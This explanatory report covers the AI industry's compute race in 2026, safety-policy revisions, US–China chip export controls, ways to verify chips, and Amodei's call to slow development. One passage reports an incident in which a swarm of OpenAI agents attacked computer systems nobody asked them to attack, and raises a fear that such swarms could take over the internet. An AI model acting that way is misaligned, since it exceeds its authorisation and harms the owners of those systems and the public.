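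Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blamed compute bought on short contracts at a much higher price, and Cape Fear Advisors puts that spending at $5 billion for the quarter. But the loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The loss is therefore weak evidence that the business is unprofitable, but it does show that ordering too little compute can be expensive.

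Some simple arithmetic shows why companies would rather order too much. Suppose a unit of compute costs *c* on a long contract, and brings in sales of *r* if customers turn up to use it, which they do with probability *p*. Ordering it pays if

*p* > *c*/*r*.

Anthropic earns a little over $2 for every dollar it spends on compute, so ordering more would be worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above roughly 50%. That ratio includes research computing. Compute that serves customers directly earns more per dollar, so an order may be justified even when demand is less likely. Several companies can apply this reasoning to the same customers. If three companies each think they have a 60% chance of winning a large contract, all three will order the chips to serve it, though only one can win it. The other two will then have expensive idle chips and a strong reason to cut prices or rush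 out a better model.

### What the cloud companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Each month, they spent more than the entire Manhattan Project cost, even after adjusting for inflation. Some of the money paid for Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but the companies say AI is the main reason for the growth.

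| | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July figure, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry slows down.

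They used to pay for this comfortably out of profits. Over the year to September 2025, they had $209 billion left after running their businesses and paying for new equipment. A year later they had $62 billion, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. Google also has $924 billion in future purchase commitments, slightly more than Anthropic's total. The suppliers now have contracts of their own to honour, so they need AI developers to keep buying.

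Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it might be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". He described the spending as a response to a rare opportunity. An investor who suspects a bubble could describe it as a race in which no company dares to stop first. Investors cannot tell from the accounts alone which description is right, because a company would build quickly in either case.

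### Rivals who own and supply one another

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's compute, own shares in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own computing needs first and learn enough about its business to compete with it better. OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells its own AI products, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to rent $38 billion of compute from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest backers.

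Musk's company is an even stranger partner, because Musk is earning money from a competitor whose founders had left the laboratory he co-founded. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity in the contract is running, which Anthropic expected by December 2026. SpaceX, the parent company, reported its first profit since listing on the stock market in October, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the profit to its AI business.

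Such ties could make the race less dangerous, because a company that owns part of its rival loses less when the rival wins. Suppose Google were the runner-up in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, with Anthropic ahead by 0.3, and minded losing as much as a disaster (an enmity of 1). The chance of disaster would be 70%. Anthropic's agreement with Google limits Google's stake to 14.99%, unless Google waives the limit. With a stake of that size, Google would keep about 15% of the prize if Anthropic won, so its enmity would fall to 0.85 and the chance of disaster to about 65%. This small improvement would vanish if Google were ahead, because Anthropic owns no such share of Google.

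The financing terms push harder in the other direction. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches compute capacity targets. Google has offered up to $20 billion, partly on condition that Anthropic's revenue reaches certain levels. Anthropic has exceeded those levels in the past, but if it slowed down, it could lose access to the money just as its bills came due. Much of what Google and Amazon invest returns to them as payment for compute. They gain from a faster race whichever developer wins, as long as the developers can pay.

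Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contract from early 2027 with three months' notice, so SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, could take away a large part of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic Direct is meant to reduce this kind of dependence, and it has made the company's commitments much larger.

On balance, the ties finance the race more than they slow it. They could still help governments track it, but public records show only some of them. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides named. For example, Anthropic has promised about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but does not name it in the prospectus.

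### Less time for testing

If companies are racing in the sense used here, we would expect them to give up some safety for speed. The clearest report of this came in April 2025, when the *Financial Times* wrote that testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with the company's new model, o3. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. The company thus accepted that testing had become shorter, but the claim that competition was the reason comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources. METR had about three weeks with o3 and cautioned that this was a relatively short time for its evaluation.

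Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, a summary of its abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google explained that the early version was experimental, but millions of people could already use it, so the label did little to protect them.

Models also came out in quicker succession. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 after 97 days and GPT-5.2 29 days after that. Altman had declared a "code red" a little over a week before GPT-5.2, after the success of Google's Gemini 3. An OpenAI executive said the model had been in preparation for months, so the code red may have affected only the release date.

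Anthropic's release pace has changed less. It released three versions of its Opus model between May and November 2025, about 13 weeks apart on average. By late October 2026 it had released at least four more, an average of 12 weeks or less apart, along with the Fable and Mythos models. Short gaps leave outside researchers less time with each version, but they don't prove that testing was careless, because a small update may need fewer tests than a new model.

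### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading developers have each published a policy that calls for stronger safeguards as its models gain more dangerous abilities. Some of these policies allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival does. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

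Anthropic had a similar clause by October 2024, in a footnote to the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a rival passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

The reasoning is sound for one company but troubling when several follow it. If each company's rules let it lower its standards toward those of the least careful developer, a single careless release can lower standards across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

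*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, explains how Anthropic's policy changed in February 2026. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of danger and it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops that promise and separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and outside experts will review some of the reports.

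An appendix contains "Commitments Related to Competitors". *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The pledge to delay therefore now depends partly on Anthropic's position in the race, and would not apply if the company were in second place, even if its leaders thought the risk was just as great.

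Anthropic changed the policy four more times by July and still listed the July version as current in early December (Anthropic, 2026). The first version had lasted 13 months before a major revision.

Anthropic explained the change in the text by arguing that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. An executive said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help.

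No public document establishes whether money played a part in the revision. The timing fits a commercial motive, because Anthropic was growing very quickly and would publish its prospectus about eight months later, and a promise to stop would have worried investors. The timing also fits Anthropic's own explanation, because the more capable its models became, the sooner it would have had to act on the old promise. Whatever the motive, competition made the old promise harder to keep, which shows that competition can weaken a safety rule.

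### A race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also raise standards, and calls this a "Race to the Top". In his view, a company that shows a safe practice is workable puts pressure on others to adopt it. Rivals can copy safety research once it is public, and customers and talented staff may prefer the more careful company. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

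The history of safety policies partly supports Amodei. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies. The companies may have been imitating one another, but the British government had also asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its summit in the autumn of 2023. Amodei's evidence about job candidates comes from his own experience, and nobody outside the companies can easily check it.

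*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces nine complaints against Anthropic that Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, listed in October 2026. They include $500 billion in compute deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, the loss of the pledge to pause, and a separate compliance policy with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Calvin also objected to a draft bill Anthropic had sent to Congress, which would have overridden parts of state safety laws.

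Amodei replied that Anthropic had done more for safety at its own expense than Calvin acknowledged in his list. It had supported a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of Mythos and refused to sell to Chinese companies. He called the compute deals and research spending ordinary business, said the new safety policy gave the company flexibility it needed, and agreed that it could have handled the draft bill better.

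Both lists can be accurate because they contain different kinds of decision. Publishing a policy or a test barely reduces a company's lead and may help it recruit. Rivals can copy these practices easily and often have. A company that promises to stop could lose its lead, so rivals have no reason to make the same promise unless they trust one another to keep it, and Anthropic gave up its own version. The race to the top is therefore most believable for practices that a company can adopt while still moving fast.

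Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being in front "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic needs the best model to influence other developers, it also needs compute, contracts and enough growth to pay for them. Other developers then see a well-financed company extending its lead, much as Altman and Musk saw Google in 2015.

At the end of November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This decision was harder to explain as good business. A month earlier Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The pause is limited evidence against that reading, because Anthropic can still sell its existing models, and a halt to general releases does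 not by itself prevent it from using newer ones in its own research. It also owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the same minimum payments however long the pause lasts.

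## The contest between the United States and China over chips

Much of what AI companies spend on compute goes to chips, and the best chips depend on a few companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Chinese developers want the same chips. Since October 2022 the American government has used its influence over these suppliers to hold China back, and China has responded with restrictions of its own.

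### Why so few companies can make AI chips

A lithography machine prints circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a disc of silicon, layer after layer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which ASML's machines produce by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. ASML began work on EUV in the late 1990s, and its customers first sold chips made with EUV in 2019. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, gave up on the technology.

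China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. For now, Chinese factories use older machines that work with deep ultraviolet light. The factories can print finer circuits with these machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and causes more defects.

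Much of TSMC's manufacturing advantage comes from making chips with fewer defects. A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres, and one speck of dust can spoil it. In the simplest model, the share of chips without defects is exp(−*Ad*), where *A* is the chip's area and *d* is the number of defects per square centimetre. For a chip of this size, the share is 45% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 9% at 0.3. Manufacturers can save some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, but they lower the defect rate mainly through years of production. Even TSMC, which announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020, did not produce chips there in volume until late 2024. SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, reached TSMC's 2018 generation of chips four or five years after TSMC did.

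An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. HBM is hard to make because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chinese companies will probably develop a replacement within years rather than decades. The Chinese memory company CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026 and can still buy American equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026).

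Design is the easiest stage of chipmaking to enter. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design AI chips. Nvidia leads partly because developers have spent almost twenty years writing programs for its CUDA software. A large company can move to another design within a few years, but it still needs someone to manufacture the chips.

The United States makes no EUV machines and only a minority of advanced chips. Its power comes from the American parts, software and tools that ASML, TSMC and their suppliers use. Under a regulation called the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology. It also persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports, though both still sell China many older machines.

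### What Nvidia may sell

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence. The main changes since 2022 were:

| Date | American action |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and the tools for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | Restricts HBM and more chipmaking tools, and blacklists 140 companies, nearly all Chinese |
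| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April–May 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, and drops plans to enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | Allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | Opens the way for the stronger H200, in return for 25% |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule |

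Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below each limit. The A800, for example, exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600, which made large training runs slower but still possible. DeepSeek used the similar H800. In 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the limit on data exchange with measures of a chip's total performance and its performance relative to its size.

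The decision on the H200 was a larger reversal. The Commerce Department had presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but it now considered each application separately. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a Bureau statement (2026) that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The conditions included testing in the United States and capping China's share at half of all such chips. In the same month, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), by IST, a technology policy institute in California, describes the two moves as mixed signals.

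An American official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then the Chinese government was restricting purchases itself, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending its approval.

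The US government also tried to restrict access to AI models directly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it would have to disable access for everyone, and the Commerce Department lifted the order a few weeks later.

### Renting what China cannot buy

Until November 2026, American rules mainly restricted where chips could be sent and did much less to restrict who could use them over the internet. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia or Thailand that it could not import. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's restricted GB300 systems in Thailand, probably to train its Kimi models. Tencent reportedly signed a five-year lease in September for Oracle's data centres in South-East Asia, and Oracle cancelled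 it in November under pressure from Washington.

The largest known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly supplied $7.5 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to data centres that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent used. Juijn and colleagues budgeted about €32,500 per chip in their plan for a European laboratory. At that price, $7.5 billion would buy roughly 200,000 chips, twice the minimum for one of the EU's planned gigafactories.

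The new rule took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the international law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H200s, or less than 1% of the chips in a gigafactory. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster on paper. Centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

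The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Commerce Department thinks buyers are more likely to pass chips on. American companies that operate there are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the Commerce Department, with writing the rule. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said later that week that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

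### How China has responded

China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and other parts. In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to any company at least half-owned by a blacklisted one. The next month China introduced a similar ownership rule, along with licences for rare earths and related technology. Foreign buyers had to tell the Chinese government how they would use the materials, which could have revealed where American weapons makers and other manufacturers were most vulnerable.

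In November each government suspended its new rules in exchange for the other doing the same. The United States has since extended its suspension to January 2027. This is a rare case in which two chokepoints led both sides to hold back, because each could quickly hurt the other's factories. But according to the Congressional Research Service, China reportedly kept slowing exports of these materials before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026.

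China has also made it harder for its companies to buy American technology. Its regulators raised security concerns about the H20 soon after Washington agreed to allow it, and they effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. They also decide which companies may import the H200 and how many. These restrictions give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers they might otherwise lose to Nvidia. Companies that build or expand chip factories in China must buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. But Huawei has relied on TSMC, using other design firms as fronts to get its Ascend chips made, and some experts think a shortage of HBM is now its main obstacle.

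On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, AI agents and some designs for AI and memory chips. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and does not cover access through websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It would therefore restrict Chinese companies from selling or moving their technology abroad more than it would restrict foreigners from using Chinese models. In April China had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent company in Singapore with Chinese origins. China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures after the American rule on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

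### What the controls have achieved

China has much less compute than the United States. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. Those machines were a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and China has reason to hide some of its own, so the true shares could be quite different. Chinese companies also use computers located in other countries, and these do not count towards China's share.

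A fivefold gap in compute may sound decisive, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. Some rough arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the leaders' training runs use four times as much compute each year, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as useful. The leaders' effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A follower with the same methods and a fifth of the compute is where the leaders were *t* years ago, where

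12^*t* = 5,

which gives *t* = 0.65, or about eight months. Halving the follower's compute would set it back by only another three months or so. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, the same cut would cost it six months. Controls therefore buy less time when AI is advancing quickly, which is when time for safety work is most valuable.

The calculation leaves out other factors that affect the gap. Distillation and published research help followers catch up. A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a company can run and customers it can serve, as well as the size of its largest model. Arbel and Tokson argue that the shortage has also pushed Chinese laboratories to use compute more efficiently. They think OpenAI's o1 shifted part of the contest from chips to methods, where Chinese researchers could innovate.

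The controls on chipmaking tools have had mixed results. American exports of this equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025. But China's total imports of it rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025, as more came from Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere. Some of this buying was probably stockpiling. China could not buy the EUV machines it most needed, but American toolmakers lost sales and Chinese factories kept expanding.

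Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Individual discoveries have involved far fewer chips. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reportedly found 32 restricted B300 chips on the networks of China Telecom, a state-owned company.

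Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first such admission. Huang still thought Nvidia had obeyed the law, because he believed it had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them, and he did not believe Megaspeed had sent chips to China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Chips pass from Nvidia to server makers, distributors and cloud companies, any of which can resell them, and Nvidia profits from every chip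 whoever ends up with it. Huang's admission settles that smuggling happens, but it is little evidence of its scale.

### Whether to keep the controls

Supporters say the controls preserve a lead that gives the United States time to be cautious. A country seven months ahead could delay a dangerous model by a few months to test it without falling behind. Some experts expect China's shortage of compute to last until at least 2030. Selling it better chips would end the shortage sooner and help its armed forces. Supporters of the controls do not necessarily favour a race. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for tighter export controls and also said that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

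Opponents reply that the controls confirm Chinese fears of American domination and so worsen the security dilemma. They also argue that the controls push China to build every stage of the supply chain itself, which would end a shared dependence that could have supported an agreement. As a hypothetical example, if China would become self-sufficient in 2035 without controls and in 2030 with them, the United States would gain a larger lead in the 2020s but lose five years of leverage in the 2030s, when AI might be far more dangerous.

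In Armstrong and colleagues' model, both arguments can be right. The leader's safety is the gap between the competitors divided by the follower's enmity, so controls help only if they widen the gap by a larger proportion than they raise enmity. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 40%. If controls widen the gap to 0.4 without changing enmity, the chance falls to 20%. If they also raise enmity to 0.8, the chance rises to 50%.

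The H200 episode is the best test so far of whether sales keep China dependent. When the United States offered a better chip, China rationed it, which is evidence against the idea that China would relax its drive for self-sufficiency if Washington sold it more. China had also set out in 2014, long before the controls, to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. But the United States had cut off supplies several times by 2026, so the controls might be why China rationed the H200. A long period of dependable sales would be a better test. If Chinese companies still moved to domestic chips at the same speed, the controls would have done little to reduce American leverage.

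The remote-access rule will test the supporters' claim. Most evidence from 2022 to 2026 comes from controls that Chinese companies could avoid by renting chips abroad. If the rule works and the lag in Chinese models grows during 2027, compute was holding them back. If the lag stays at about seven months, better methods or undetected chips are making up for the loss. Neither result would show that a lead makes the United States more careful. Showing that would require American developers to accept delays when the lead grew and resist them when it shrank. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by saying that "losing this race is not an option", which suggests that some people who want to protect the lead would rather extend it than use it to take more care.

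### Checking an agreement through chips

The suppliers that make export controls possible could also help two governments check a limit they had both accepted. The governments could start with a register of every advanced chip, listing its owner and location. So few factories make these chips that officials could count them as they left the production line and compare the count with sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks of HBM, so a hidden batch of 100,000 chips would leave 800,000 stacks unaccounted for. Chips sold before the register began would be harder to trace, but if the world's compute doubled every year, they would provide only an eighth of it after three years.

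A register requires only laws and cooperation from a few companies, not new technology. The Diffusion Rule would have given the US government much of the information for one through licences, and would have limited total computing power for most countries. The Congressional Research Service says that without the rule, the Commerce Department arguably lacks enough information about global sales to monitor suspected smuggling. The November rule restores some of the department's access to this information, but only for some countries and buyers.

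Officials would then need to check that chips stayed where they were registered. A trusted server can send a chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns, and measure how long the round trip takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. A chip in Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, 4,500 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer unless someone steals its key and answers from another machine. The method also fails if the owner disconnects the chip, though inspectors would have reason to visit if it stayed offline for long.

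Huang told the senators that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. When Reuters reported on Nvidia's location software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it, which makes it of little use against a customer who wants to cheat. Bills in Congress would require the Commerce Department to set security standards for chips. Location checks are ready for use with cooperative owners, but they are not yet reliable against a government that could take a chip apart to extract its key.

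Inspectors can confirm that the chips are physically present, and they need not look at all of them. If an owner has removed a fraction *f* of the registered chips and inspectors look for *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 5% of the chips are missing, 60 checks give a 95% chance of discovering it, however large the data centre is, and 300 checks are enough if 1% are missing. This works only if the inspectors choose the chips and can open any server. Huang said of Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". The refusal was a useful warning, but as a commercial supplier Nvidia could do little more than stop selling to the company, which it did in June 2025. Trade records reportedly show that Nvidia's chips continued to reach firms linked to Megaspeed after that.

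Checking what the chips are doing is even harder, because inspectors might learn secrets about the models. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights or training, and that the United States sees no reason to restrict its own industry. Counting and locating chips would reveal much less, so governments could start there while researchers develop ways to verify how the chips are used. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, developing those methods will probably take a few years of serious effort.

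An agreement would also have to cover American data centres, or China would regard the checks as disguised export controls. It already suspects this of Nvidia's chips, and each use of location software to catch Chinese smugglers makes it less likely to accept the same software in a treaty. Engineers from both countries would probably have to examine the design. China would also have to let inspectors count the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei, because no foreign supplier could count them. Those are now a minority of the world's AI chips, and a register of TSMC's output would cover most of the rest. As China makes more of its own chips, any agreement will depend more on access to Chinese factories.

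## The companies' call to slow down in 2026

Counting chips could help verify a slowdown, but companies or governments first have to agree to one. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies said they wanted to. Most of them had ignored a similar request three years earlier.

### The open letter of 2023

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk also signed, and he started his own AI company the same year.

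No leading developer paused. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause would help. Two months after the letter, he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary promises to the Biden White House, including outside testing of their models.

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

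This argument is stronger for research than for institutions. The letter also asked for time to set up regulators, audits and liability rules, which governments could have worked on before the models became dangerous. In November 2026, Amodei was still outlining what an American law might contain.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September 2026. Earlier that week, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes the industry's new consensus as following from that warning.

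Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and he feared this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

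METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which supports the first reason, at least for one company. The six-to-twelve-month forecast is Amodei's own judgement.

He uses *pacing* to mean deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. "Dario is right," Musk wrote. Altman agreed, and Hassabis joined them within hours. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that it was hard to imagine companies restraining themselves with so much money at stake, especially if they were unsure what their competitors would do.

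The proposal has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

A company can take only the first step, admitting outside evaluators, alone. Anthropic promised to do so immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit them. The evaluators would come from an organisation such as METR and have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks.

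A company that accepted evaluators would give up some privacy but slow down very little, which may be why two rivals accepted them so quickly. Evaluators would be most useful if companies later agreed to slow down. An evaluator inside each company could tell the others whether it was keeping the agreement, giving them the assurance that cooperation in a stag hunt requires.

However, the comparison with banking makes the plan look better than it is. A bank supervisor works for the state and has legal powers, whereas an evaluator needs the company's permission to do its work. The company can also limit what the evaluator publishes, as Anthropic did when it blacked out much of METR's evidence.

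### The problem of competition law

The second step could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company is free to decide on its own to improve its products more slowly. But if it does so because its rivals have promised to do the same, the promise may break the law, even though customers see the same products either way.

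In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's largest carmakers over a similar agreement, in which they had agreed not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled, without admitting guilt, by promising not to do it again. An AI agreement would differ from theirs because it would delay technology that might harm the public, rather than equipment that would have protected it.

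A 1978 ruling makes that difference hard to use in court. A society of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would be unsafe. The Supreme Court ruled that nobody can defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. It said anyone who believes this should ask Congress for an exemption, and that a general exception for dangerous goods would amount to repealing the Act.

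Amodei anticipated the problem and wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for agreeing to slow down, seeking an injunction and three times their losses. The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and they present his request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk. They do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns. They also point out that Congress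 had passed no exemption and no agency had ordered a slowdown.

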